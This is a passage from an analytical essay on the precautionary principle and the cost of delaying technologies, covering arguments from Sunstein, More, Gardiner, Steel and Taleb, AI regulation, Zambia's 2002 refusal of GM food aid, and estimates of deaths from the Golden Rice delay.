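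The reply works where the evidence for one harm is much stronger than the evidence for the other. It is weaker in medicine, where there may be good evidence that a drug harms some patients and equally good evidence that withholding it harms others. Raising the standard of evidence does not help if the evidence for both harms meets it.

### Bare possibilities

Manson made a related objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which demands precautions against any merely possible catastrophe. Blaise Pascal had argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. The catastrophe principle has the same problem. It supports banning advanced AI because AI could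 kill everyone, but it also supports allowing it because a future plague that only advanced AI could stop might kill everyone. If a bare possibility is enough to justify a precaution, these two arguments cancel out.

Most defenders of precaution therefore count only credible threats, though it is hard to say how much evidence makes a threat credible. Turner and Hartzell warn that too high a standard would exclude the uncertain cases the principle was meant for. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager. That is right if there are specific reasons to expect the danger, such as a known mechanism or worrying experimental results, and if the evidence that a ban would cause some other catastrophe is much weaker.

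### The proactionary principle

More wanted to replace the precautionary principle altogether. More's first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* grew out of the 2004 summit for which Kurzweil wrote his statement. The version of July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), announces nine component rules and then lists ten. The main ones are:

- People who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof.
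- Decision-makers must estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning the technology.
- Known threats to health and the environment take precedence over hypothetical ones.
- Technological risks and natural risks receive the same treatment.
- Restrictions are worth considering only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and they must be proportionate to it.
- Decision-makers must return to the question later, when conditions may have changed.

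The other rules call for objectivity, openness and simplicity, and rank threats. For example, threats to people come before threats to other species.

Much of this is compatible with moderate precaution. The European Commission also wants proportionate measures and a comparison of costs, and Sunstein, like More, complains that advocates of precaution forget the harm restrictions can do. More also claims that if the principle had been widely used in the past, the world would not have electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water. That may be true of one version he quotes, which forbids any new technology until science proves it harmless. Most defenders of the principle ask only that developers show safety to some reasonable standard.

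More differs from them mainly over the burden of proof and probability. A tiny chance of killing everyone would hardly count as significantly probable, however high the expected number of deaths. A disaster that has never happened will also look hypothetical beside diseases that kill people every day, so the rule about known threats would nearly always rank it last.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. A company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to study it, but may prefer not to know if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, note that views on how much knowledge is needed before acting often depend on who benefits. In their example, fossil fuel companies gain from acting sooner but do not bear the full burden of the contamination. With a new medicine, patients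 may also gain from speed.

### When avoiding the worst is rational

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. Suppose one policy will be worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

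In a 2006 paper Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

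*‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation when the odds are unknown, repeats his example of a choice between two options. The first leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the second either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, nearly everyone would choose the second and give up the chance of an extra $50.

The condition about gains matters most to the dispute between Joy and Kurzweil. A patient with a fatal disease does not "care little" about a technology that might cure it. The more people die because of a delay, the less Gardiner's argument supports the delay. Broad relinquishment of biotechnology clearly does not meet the condition. The Foresight Institute's rule easily does, because following it means giving up very little that anybody needs.

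Critics say the conditions make the argument trivial, since nobody objects to avoiding a catastrophe when that means giving up almost nothing. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses precautionary practices in navigation to argue that several separate practices match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

*‘We simply do not know’* tries to extend Gardiner's idea to cases where caution means giving up a lot. It suggests that even without probabilities, regulators can often judge how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15, the choice depends on what the numbers stand for, because the one-point difference between the worst cases could be trivial or a matter of life and death. The essay also warns that a society that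 spent heavily to prevent every possible catastrophe could become too poor to deal with nearly certain dangers.

### Steel's proportionality requirement

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel responds to Sunstein's objection. He agrees with critics that earlier replies, including Gardiner's, leave the principle either contradictory or trivial. His own version starts from the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when threats are serious. Decision-makers then fill in the three blanks to suit the case, subject to a proportionality requirement made up of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

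The rule "if an activity might lead to mass death, stop it" supports a ban on all genetic engineering, which might possibly lead to a plague. But the ban might also lead to mass death, by leaving the world without a vaccine when a natural plague arrives, so the rule forbids the ban too. One can try to avoid this contradiction by requiring stronger evidence of harm or choosing a different precaution. Forbidding laboratories to make a known lethal virus more contagious would probably avoid it, since there is a plausible route from such work to a pandemic and much less reason to think that stopping the work would cause one.

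In Steel's scheme, evidence about the harm from delay therefore helps to show whether a precaution would itself do serious harm. Efficiency then rules out needlessly burdensome restraint. Hard cases remain because people will disagree about how serious a threat is and how much evidence to require. When both the technology and the ban clearly threaten many lives, the ban may fail Steel's test, but that does not show that the technology is safe.

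### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability and risk, and his co-authors apply the strong form of the principle only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves no way to recover, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*).

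A gambler who goes bankrupt cannot play again, so a risk that looks small in one game becomes serious over many. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is:

**chance of survival = (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Risk of ruin each time | After 1 exposure | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 37% | practically zero |
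| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

A person who accepts a 1 percent risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one, and after a hundred such decisions the chance of survival is only 37 percent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They say past safety doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful. They also think scepticism about scientific models should make people more careful, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

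The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to risks that recur at about the same size. If engineers learn and halve the risk each time, starting from 1 percent, the chance of surviving even an endless series of such risks is about 98 percent. The technology may also reduce some other risk of ruin. Suppose natural plagues carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and a new technology would end that danger but carries a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction. Refusing it gives a 90 percent chance of surviving the century, and accepting it gives 99 percent.

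The paper also argues that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This argument would cover even a risk taken once, but it brings back the problem of many gods. If restraint also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, both choices have infinite expected harm and nobody can compare them. Putting a very large but finite value on survival solves this problem. Avoiding a one-in-ten-thousand risk to eight billion people would then justify a delay that caused up to 800,000 deaths, or more if people not yet born count too.

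### Does the ruin argument apply to GM crops?

Taleb and colleagues think small-scale nuclear power does not call for the precautionary principle, because its accidents are mostly local and experts have studied them closely. But they want severe limits on GM crops. Engineered plants can cross with wild ones, and nobody can then separate them. They argue that traditional breeding changes crops gradually, so harmful variations die out locally, while genetic engineering suddenly changes crops that farmers soon plant everywhere. By 2014 almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified, and companies did not have to test such foods on people before selling them.

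The main objection is that a ban could also lead to many deaths. Sunstein made this point about golden rice in 2003, and *‘We simply do not know’* repeats it for GM food in general, which could provide cheap nutrition to people in extreme poverty. The essay adds that GM crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples of looming catastrophe. Taleb and his co-authors could reply that hunger, however terrible, is not ruin, but this works only if GM crops do threaten ruin.

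The paper's case is weakest where it moves from the spread of engineered genes to the collapse of the world's food supply. It shows that these genes can spread and would be hard to recall, but a gene can spread widely without destroying anything essential. A collapse would require a mechanism that could make many crops fail in many climates before farmers could switch to others. The paper's clearest example of a crop disaster is the Irish potato famine, which involved a conventional crop. The famine is a good argument against planting one variety everywhere, whether or not it is engineered.

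The long record of people eating GM food counts against the claim that the food is commonly harmful, but it does not rule out a rare catastrophe. The ruin argument is much more convincing for an engineered virus, which can kill people and spread between them. Joy's worry about self-replication was of this kind. A microbe that makes insulin inside a sealed factory tank poses no such threat, so the argument does not support banning genetic engineering as a whole.

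### The value of waiting

Economists have a more modest reason for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, known as option value. This holds even if the possible losses are finite and the decision-maker does not dislike risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rainforest. A country that leaves it standing can still cut it down later, but can hardly restore it afterward.

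In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and an ordinary vaccine will end it in ten years. Scientists have engineered a microbe that could end it now. The microbe has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of spreading out of control and killing 200,000 people. Nobody can recall it after release. A study would show for certain whether it is safe.

| Choice | Lives saved on average |
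|---|---|
| Release now | 40,000 |
| Study for one year, then release only if safe | 72,000 |
| Study for five years, then release only if safe | 40,000 |
| Study for eight years, then release only if safe | 16,000 |
| Wait one year, learn nothing, then release | 32,000 |

The study prevents 40,000 deaths on average, because there is a 20 percent chance that the microbe would kill 200,000 people. Each year of waiting loses 8,000 lives on average, because there is an 80 percent chance that the microbe is safe and would have saved 10,000. After five years the lives lost by waiting equal the deaths prevented, so a longer study does more harm than good. Waiting without learning anything loses 8,000 lives a year on average and prevents no deaths. If the government could recall the microbe at the first sign of trouble, a small release might be the fastest way to learn. More's advice to learn by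 acting therefore suits reversible technologies best.

Delaying a technology can do irreversible harm, just as releasing it can, because people may die during the study. Those deaths belong in the same calculation, as a reason against waiting. The difference is that a government can still release the microbe after waiting a year, but it cannot undo a release. Delaying a restriction can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a century or more, so a country that delays cutting its emissions also closes off options. Economists have applied an option model of this kind to golden rice.

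Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save might still give more weight to deaths that the technology causes. Steel rejects a similar defence of precaution. He points out that a government that bans something is also acting, so it cannot treat the resulting deaths as mere omissions.

### What the cost of delay defeats

The cost-of-delay argument defeats any rule that demands restraint on the mere possibility of harm and counts only the harm from going ahead. It also defeats the demand that developers prove a technology completely harmless, since nobody can prove that and people may die while developers try. The Wingspread Statement withstands this argument only if its call to examine every alternative includes considering the people who would suffer from restraint.

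The Rio principle remains defensible because it calls only for cost-effective measures. Gardiner's rule is also defensible where caution means giving up little, but most broad bans don't meet that condition. Steel's version remains defensible because it requires checking the harm a precaution might do, and so does a delay to gather information, as long as the information is worth more than the lives lost while waiting for it. The ruin argument remains defensible in a limited form. A credible threat to everyone can justify a delay that leads to many deaths, but only if the delay reduces the total risk of ruin, including risks the technology might have prevented.

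### Applying the principle to AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and discusses how the precautionary principle applies to AI's threat to human existence. It describes the resistance to a proposed California law on the most advanced models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the law would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". This repeats the objection to bare possibilities, which has force only if the threats are not credible. The paper also considers whether cost-benefit analysis is appropriate at all when so much is unknown and the possible harm is so severe.

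The principle may not have enough force in international law to settle the matter. Sunstein cited legal scholars who were still divided over whether it had become binding on all states. Rio's wording concerns the environment, so extending it to AI requires an argument. Even then, under a rule like Rio's, a government could not use unsettled science as an excuse for ignoring AI risk, but it would not have to stop AI. Because the rule requires measures to be cost-effective, the government could also count the treatments that a halt might delay.

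*‘We simply do not know’* doubts that anybody has grounds for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. Some narrower decisions don't depend on knowing the odds. If the harm from some use of AI would cost $500 million, and the benefits lie anywhere between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban is a bad idea whatever the odds. That method fails for advanced AI, where the worst outcome is extinction and the best might be cures for many diseases. The essay admits that ruling out AI's worst outcomes would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety, but still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the threat is a genuine catastrophe, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

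Strong measures need not include a long halt. A pause in AI development has option value only if researchers learn something during it that would change the decision, such as how to tell whether a powerful system is safe. That depends partly on whether they can learn it from existing systems or only by building more capable ones. If they need more capable systems, a pause on building them would lead to more deaths each year without bringing a safe launch nearer. Formal models of when to launch advanced AI have to include an assumption about whether researchers need those systems.

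## Case history: genetically modified food aid in southern Africa, 2002 to 2003

Kurzweil claimed that opposition to GM food aid worsened famine in Africa. The best-known refusal came in 2002, when Zambia rejected American maize during a food crisis. Some of the food was already in Zambian warehouses, so the delay is unusually easy to measure.

Two official inquiries followed the crisis as it happened. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published *Foreign Assistance* (2003). The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that delivers food aid, sent its own evaluation team to the region three times, and the team's leader reported the results in *Real-Time Evaluation of WFP's Response to the Southern Africa Crisis* (Bennett, 2003).

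### The failed harvests

Between December 2001 and May 2002, dry spells withered the maize in parts of southern Africa, and floods, late rain and frost ruined crops in others. Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Swaziland, Zambia and Zimbabwe together harvested 5.2 million tonnes of cereals, 29 percent less than their average for the previous five years. Zambia's harvest was down by 33 percent and Zimbabwe's by 67 percent. By January 2003, assessors thought 15.3 million people, about a quarter of the population, were at risk of famine.

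GAO concluded that the weather alone would not have caused a crisis. Zimbabwe's government had seized commercial farms without keeping them productive. Malawi's government had sold its entire 167,000-tonne grain reserve after international lenders pressed it to sell a large part. Many families were too poor to buy food even where shops had it, and HIV had infected between 13 and about 33 percent of adults, which left fewer people able to farm.

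Hunger had already killed people in Malawi before Zambia refused any maize. The charity ActionAid estimated that at least 500 to 1,000 people died there between January and April 2002, and a Malawian official put the toll at 1,200 between December 2001 and June 2002.

### The dispute over American maize

In July 2002 WFP launched an operation to feed about 10 million people. The United States eventually supplied about 68 percent of the food aid that reached the region. It had sent ships loaded with maize before the official appeals went out, according to the Institute for the Study of International Migration's *Genetically modified food in the Southern Africa Food Crisis of 2002-2003*. American grain companies usually mixed GM and conventional maize, so any shipment might contain both.

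Much of the dispute was about whether the maize was whole or milled. Milled maize cannot grow, but farmers can plant whole kernels, and the resulting plants can cross with other maize nearby.

Zimbabwe was the first to object, turning down 14,300 tonnes of American maize in December 2001 because nobody could certify it as free of GM grain, though it soon accepted a shipment of milled maize. Zambia's vice-president said in June 2002 that his country would gladly take the maize Zimbabwe had refused. But a public debate began that month, with strong backing from the main opposition party, and on 16 August the government suspended all imports and distribution of GM food. Seven Zambian scientists then visited the United States, South Africa and several European countries, and advised the government to keep the ban. The government made its decision final on 29 October. Unlike its neighbours, Zambia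 refused even milled GM maize.

Swaziland accepted the maize without requiring milling. Malawi, Mozambique and Lesotho asked for milling but enforced the requirement with varying strictness, and Malawi did not let it slow deliveries. Zimbabwe was much stricter, and at one point more than 80,000 tonnes of American maize was waiting in foreign ports for Zimbabwean permits.

The United States would not mill the maize before shipping it. Its officials said milling would double the cost of the aid, and that agreeing to it might suggest whole maize was unsafe. WFP therefore had to arrange milling in the region, which could add as much as $80 per tonne. Maize meal also kept for only three months, compared with twelve for whole maize.

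Sources differ on how much maize Zambia refused. Bennett mentions 15,000 tonnes that WFP had to remove from the country. *UN aid agency donates GM-free food aid to Zambia* (2003), a report by the news agency dpa, gives 50,000 tonnes. GAO counts 76,000 tonnes, with 19,000 already in Zambian stores and 57,000 intended for Zambia. Bennett's figure probably covers only the stock inside the country, which may have shrunk before WFP moved it because people had looted some of the stores. GAO's total is the best measure of what Zambia gave up, because it includes food that had not yet arrived. That much maize would have fed 1.5 million people for three months.

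### Why governments objected

President Levy Mwanawasa said he would not use Zambians as guinea pigs. Americans had eaten GM maize since 1996, but critics pointed out that southern Africans eat maize at almost every meal, and that nobody had tested its effects on people weakened by hunger. These were reasonable concerns, but there was little evidence of danger. In August 2002 WFP, the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) jointly said that the maize was unlikely to endanger human health.

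Governments also worried that farmers would plant the kernels and spread engineered genes into local maize. Andrew Natsios, the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), dismissed this, saying that starving people eat seeds rather than plant them. The political scientist Noah Zerbe replies in *Feeding the famine?* (2004) that Mexican farmers had planted GM maize they received as aid. Some gene flow was therefore plausible, but it is less clear how much it would have mattered, since American varieties were poorly suited to southern African conditions. Milling would have removed the risk, so gene flow cannot explain why Zambia refused milled maize.

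The third worry was about exports to Europe, where many shoppers avoided GM food. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg gives the most specific account in *Starved for Science* (2008). He writes that British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a Zambian company that sold them vegetables, and warned that its exports of organic baby corn would be at risk if GM maize entered the country as aid. Agriflora and other exporters asked Mwanawasa to reject the aid, and he did.

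Paarlberg's account fits the Zambian scientists' report, which named baby corn and honey among the exports at risk. It would also explain why official reassurance from Europe made little difference. The European Commission's delegation in Zambia said in August that growing GM maize would not affect a country's right to export other farm products to the European Union (EU), but supermarkets were still free to refuse those products.

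The exporters' request does not prove that they decided the matter. Zerbe thinks the timing of the decision and pressure from Zambian maize farmers mattered at least as much as health concerns. Forecasters expected a surplus at the next harvest, and farmers feared that American aid arriving at the same time would lower their prices. Bennett reports similar speculation about commercial motives after Zambia objected to some South African maize over a plant disease unrelated to genetic engineering.

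The scientists concluded that GM maize was likely to erode local varieties, that its safety was not settled and that planting it might damage exports. These conclusions all concern the risks of accepting the maize and leave out the risk that people would go hungry without it, the kind of omission Sunstein complains about. GAO asked seven outside experts to review the scientists' report, and those who gave an opinion disagreed about whether it was fair and accurate. Four of the experts suggested milling the maize as a way to limit the risks while feeding people.

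### The case against American aid

Natsios accused groups opposed to GM food of putting millions of lives at risk. Zerbe thinks much of the blame belongs to the United States, which insisted on sending its own crops rather than giving money. According to Zerbe, Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize, and India had a far larger stock of grain. Many American grain elevators were separating GM from conventional maize by then, so the United States could also have supplied some conventional maize.

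Zerbe is right that other food existed, since WFP later bought a lot of it. Buying food in the region with cash would often have been faster too. WFP officials estimated that donated crops took three to five months to reach people in need, while food bought in the region took one to three. But a national stockpile is not necessarily for sale, and buying hundreds of thousands of tonnes at short notice can raise prices for everyone else.

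Zerbe is less convincing on motives. He argues that the shipments had little to do with hunger and were meant to spread GM crops in Africa and isolate Europe, where American maize sales had fallen from $305 million in 1995 to $2 million in 2001. The United States did want more countries to accept GM crops, but it had sent maize to Africa for decades, and Mozambique and Zambia had accepted it for years. Its officials may simply have been sending their usual food aid. Zerbe himself says aid to Africa disposed of only a small part of the American surplus.

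American and European officials accused each other of putting politics ahead of hungry people. In July 2002 the State Department told its embassies to urge governments in the region to let in all food aid, including GM food, during the crisis. One unnamed American official said, "Beggars can't be choosers." Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, later blamed Europe's moratorium on new GM crops for frightening African governments. The European Commission replied that food aid should not be used to promote GM food or get rid of surpluses, and criticised the United States for refusing to pay for milling.

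Zerbe says the EU would not officially declare GM food safe. But in August the EU's delegation in Zambia had said that European scientists had found no evidence that the GM maize varieties they had assessed harmed health. That statement made it harder to argue that the EU had persuaded Zambia to refuse the aid. Still, the EU had approved no new GM foods since 1998, so Zambians could reasonably wonder how much confidence Europeans had in such foods.

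Some of the confusion came from the UN. The head of FAO wrongly wrote that an international treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, recommended milling all GM food aid. He corrected the mistake after the United States complained, but FAO's representatives in Malawi and Zimbabwe repeated it.

### The search for other food

Before the ban, WFP's operation in Zambia was going well. Bennett gives the number of people it planned to reach each month and the number it actually reached:

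| Month | Planned | Reached | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 869,000 | 800,000 | 92% |
| August | 869,000 | 231,000 | 27% |
| September | 1,502,000 | 406,000 | 27% |
| October | 1,502,000 | 414,000 | 28% |
| November | 1,502,000 | 830,000 | 55% |
| December | 1,706,000 | 681,000 | 40% |
| January 2003 | 1,500,000 | 2,040,000 | 136% |

WFP had expected to buy about 15 percent of the operation's food in the region. By June 2003 it had bought about 334,000 tonnes there, mostly in South Africa, and another 121,000 tonnes elsewhere. South Africa's government gave 100,000 tonnes of maize. The United States sent Zambia 15,000 tonnes each of sorghum and bulgur wheat as substitutes, although supplies of both were limited. In January 2003, dpa reported that WFP was providing 80,000 tonnes of non-GM food to Zambia.

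These supplies took time to organise. South Africa grew GM maize too, so WFP had to find silos that held none. It also had to move the rejected maize out of Zambia while other food was coming in. In November, 116 trucks that the Red Cross had set aside for Zambia had almost nothing to carry.

Deliveries recovered just as the hungriest months began, which probably prevented a much worse outcome. But because of the lost months, WFP could not stock remote districts before the rains made many roads impassable, and people in some of those districts went without regular deliveries even after the new food arrived.

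How much of the shortfall the ban caused depends on how much food WFP would have provided without it. From August to December, WFP planned to provide about 7.1 million monthly rations in Zambia and provided 2.6 million. If it had kept providing 92 percent of planned rations, as it did in July, it would have provided about 4 million more. That probably overstates the loss, because the plan grew by almost three-quarters in September and WFP was short of food throughout the region. If it had provided about 54 percent, as it did across the other five countries in those months, Zambia would have received about 1.25 million more. That probably understates the loss, because the GM dispute also slowed deliveries in some of those countries.

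### Hunger and deaths

GAO found that governments, traders and aid agencies covered about 93 percent of the gap between the cereals the six countries needed and what they had at home. Commercial imports came to 1.72 million tonnes and food aid to at least 0.73 million tonnes, or 60 percent of the planned aid. That was enough to avert famine but not widespread hunger, partly because much of the food came late.

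GAO names the GM dispute as one of three main obstacles to the aid effort, along with slow donations and poor transport. By the end of December, donors had promised 18 percent less than WFP needed for delivery in the second half of 2002, and the EU's first confirmed donation to the regional operation came only in October. A railway from the coast to Malawi needed repairs during the crisis. Bennett suggests that the long delay between donors' promises and the food's arrival may have mattered more than problems within particular countries, including the GM dispute.

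Results in other countries also suggest that the ban was only part of the problem. From July to November, WFP reached 45 percent of the people it planned to help in Zambia, compared with 40 percent in Mozambique, 35 percent in Lesotho and 30 percent in Zimbabwe, none of which had banned GM food completely. In Mozambique, WFP had trouble reaching the worst-hit districts and lacked local partners there. Zambia was unusual because its deliveries had been close to target until the government stopped them.

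The national total is also weak evidence of whether poor families could eat. On paper, Zambia received considerably more cereal than it needed to cover its shortfall, but most of the imported maize went to the cities. Fewer than 10 percent of the 48 villages in one survey said maize was readily available.

Zambia's committee for assessing food shortages surveyed households about the months from August to December. It found that 78 percent had eaten fewer meals, and 58 percent had gone an entire day without food. About a third had sold more livestock than usual, which would leave them poorer in the next crisis. Some people ate poisonous wild plants, and teachers reported that more children than usual were dropping out of school.

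The evidence on malnutrition is less alarming. Bennett found no major increase in wasting (dangerously low weight for height) among Zambian children. Surveys of selected districts in Zambia, Malawi, Mozambique and Swaziland around the end of 2002 generally found acute malnutrition in 2 to 8 percent of young children, below the 10 to 15 percent typical of a severe food crisis. But these surveys could have missed small areas of severe hunger, and they did not cover adults.

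GAO gives no death toll for Zambia, and neither inquiry estimates how many people died because of the ban. The deaths the inquiries report were mainly in Malawi, before the ban, and in a few remote districts of Mozambique. People in Zambia may still have died because of the ban. Hunger often kills by making people more vulnerable to disease, and such deaths are easy to miss in a country where AIDS was already killing many adults.

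To estimate how many deaths, if any, the ban caused, researchers would need death rates from the affected districts before and during the ban, and from similar districts where deliveries continued. Even then, they would struggle to separate the ban's effect from those of drought, disease and high prices. The number of missed rations can't replace these data, because some families found other food.

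Kurzweil's claim is partly right. Zambia's refusal almost certainly made hunger worse for several months, but the region avoided a famine in 2002 and 2003, so the refusal did not worsen one. Even USAID, which had strongly opposed the ban, told GAO that its effect on food deliveries was "not catastrophic". USAID explained that only one country had refused outright, so WFP could send the maize elsewhere and find other donors for Zambia.

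A wider ban could have been far more dangerous. About 84 percent of the American food, or more than half of all the food aid the region received, might have contained GM ingredients. If all six governments had refused this food at once, WFP would have had to replace several hundred thousand tonnes while several countries competed for the same supplies. GAO advised the US government to find out before the next crisis which countries were likely to refuse GM food, and to decide how to help those that did.

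## Golden Rice: feeding trials and estimates of lives lost to delay

Kurzweil's other example of harm from the campaign against GM crops was the delay to Golden Rice, whose grains contain beta-carotene, a pigment the body turns into vitamin A. Nobody knows how many people died because Zambia refused food aid, but several writers have estimated how many died for lack of Golden Rice.

Children who lack vitamin A can go blind, and their weakened immune systems make them more likely to die of infections such as measles. Estimates of how many lives golden rice could save vary widely. Stone (2015) recalls in *On Golden Rice* that *Time* magazine presented the rice on a 2000 cover as able to save a million children a year. Ingo Potrykus, one of its two inventors, told Oliver Prange in an interview that it could save 40,000 a year in India alone. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*,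 the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg wrote that the rice had been delayed for 12 years and that eight million children had died from vitamin A deficiency in that time. His figure includes every child death from the deficiency, but the rice would have reached only some of those children and saved only some of those it reached.

### How much beta-carotene the rice contains

Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. In 1999 Potrykus and Peter Beyer got the grain to make it by adding a gene from the daffodil and another from a soil bacterium. The first version contained about 2 micrograms (µg) per gram of rice, according to *Genetic Manipulation for Improved Nutritional Quality in Rice*, and some estimates put it at 1.6. In 2005 another team replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize, which raised the content about 23-fold, according to *Explicating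 genetic architecture governing nutritional quality in pigmented rice*. The best of these plants reached about 35 µg per gram.

Those plants, however, were an American variety called Kaybonnet, which Asian farmers do not grow. *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* (Swamy, Marundan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines received six second-generation candidates and chose one, GR2E, which carried a single intact copy of the new genes. IRRI then crossed it five times with popular Asian varieties. The selected Philippine lines contained roughly 4 to 6 µg of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram, and the Bangladeshi lines 12 to 14.

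Farm harvests in the Philippines gave similar results. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 3.45 to 5.45 µg per gram of milled rice after two months in storage, and about 2.5 µg per gram after cooking.

### The feeding trials

The body converts only part of the beta-carotene in food into vitamin A, and the share depends on the food. The World Health Organization (WHO) assumes that 12 µg of beta-carotene from plants makes 1 µg of vitamin A. Guangwen Tang and colleagues measured the ratio for Golden Rice in 2009. They grew the rice in heavy water, which labelled its beta-carotene with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to *Nutritionally Enhanced Food Crops; Progress and Perspectives*, five healthy adults each ate one serving of 130 to 200 grams, containing 0.99 to 1.53 milligrams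 of beta-carotene. The researchers tracked the labelled vitamin A in the volunteers' blood for 36 days. On average, 3.8 µg of beta-carotene made 1 µg of vitamin A.

That is a much better ratio than WHO's, probably because the pigment in rice sits in starch rather than inside the tough cells of a green leaf. But the experiment was very small, and its volunteers were healthy. *Genetically Modified Plants* reports an objection from Vandana Shiva, an Indian campaigner against GM crops, that people need fat to absorb beta-carotene and rice contains very little fat. A malnourished child may therefore absorb less beta-carotene than a well-fed adult. The test rice was also about three times as rich in beta-carotene as the cooked rice from the Philippine farms.

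In 2012 Tang and colleagues published a second trial, which compared Golden Rice with spinach and with pure beta-carotene in oil in Chinese children aged six to eight. The rice did about as well as the oil and far better than the spinach, with a conversion ratio of 2.3 to 1. The *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* retracted the paper in July 2015 because the researchers had violated informed consent by not telling the families that the rice was genetically modified. The journal did not dispute the measurements in its retraction notice, so they may well be right, but the only published ratio for Golden Rice that has not been retracted comes from the earlier trial in five adults.

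That ratio can be used to check Kurzweil's claim that about seven ounces (200 grams) of Golden Rice a day would provide all the vitamin A a child needs. At 1.6 µg per gram, 200 grams of dry rice contains 320 µg of beta-carotene. Dividing by 3.8 gives 84 µg of vitamin A, compared with the recommended 400 µg a day for a young child. The last two columns allow for losses, assuming that 65 percent of the beta-carotene survives storage and 60 percent of the remainder survives cooking.

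| Beta-carotene per gram | Vitamin A from 200 g | Share of 400 µg | After storage and cooking | Share of 400 µg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 µg (first version) | 84 µg | 21% | 33 µg | 8% |
| 6.3 µg (average of two field studies) | 332 µg | 83% | 129 µg | 32% |
| 35 µg (best laboratory plants) | 1,842 µg | 461% | 718 µg | 180% |

Kurzweil's claim is true of the best laboratory plants, but not of the first version of Golden Rice or of the rice farmers have since grown. Few young children eat 200 grams of dry rice a day, and a reasonable guess for India is about 120 grams.

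Critics of the first version were right that a child would have needed a lot of it to get enough vitamin A from rice alone. Greenpeace said in 2005 that a two-year-old would need about 3 kilograms of rice a day, and Michael Pollan wrote that an 11-year-old would need 15 pounds a day, cooked. On the assumptions in the table, a young child would have needed about 2.4 kilograms a day, measured dry. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody expected children to get all their vitamin A from rice. A food that supplied a third of the requirement could still help many children whose diets fall a little short.

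### Does extra vitamin A prevent deaths?

Neither feeding trial tested whether Golden Rice prevents illness or death. Greiner (2016), in *Don't Eat the Yellow Rice*, complains that Golden Rice's promoters advertised it as a solution before running the larger trials that would show whether it worked in ordinary life. Anyone estimating the deaths from delay therefore has to use the effect measured in trials of something else, usually the high-dose vitamin A capsules that health workers give to young children every few months.

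The older trials suggested that the capsules cut child deaths by about 24 percent. DEVTA, a later trial in northern India, included about a million children, more than all the other trials put together. It found a reduction of only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance.

How much DEVTA changes the average depends on how the trials are combined. A fixed-effects analysis assumes that every trial measured the same true effect, so DEVTA, the largest, dominates, and the combined reduction is 12 percent. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies by place, which gives the smaller trials more weight, and the reduction remains 24 percent. The second assumption is more realistic, because deficiency and measles were more common in some places than in others. But DEVTA's result is closer to what a large public programme achieves, and the trial took place in the country that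 matters most to the estimates for Golden Rice.

Trials of vitamin A capsules are also an imperfect guide to the effects of Golden Rice, because a capsule delivers a very large dose at once, while the rice would supply a little every day. Daily doses might work better or worse, and the capsule trials can't show which.

### Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate for India

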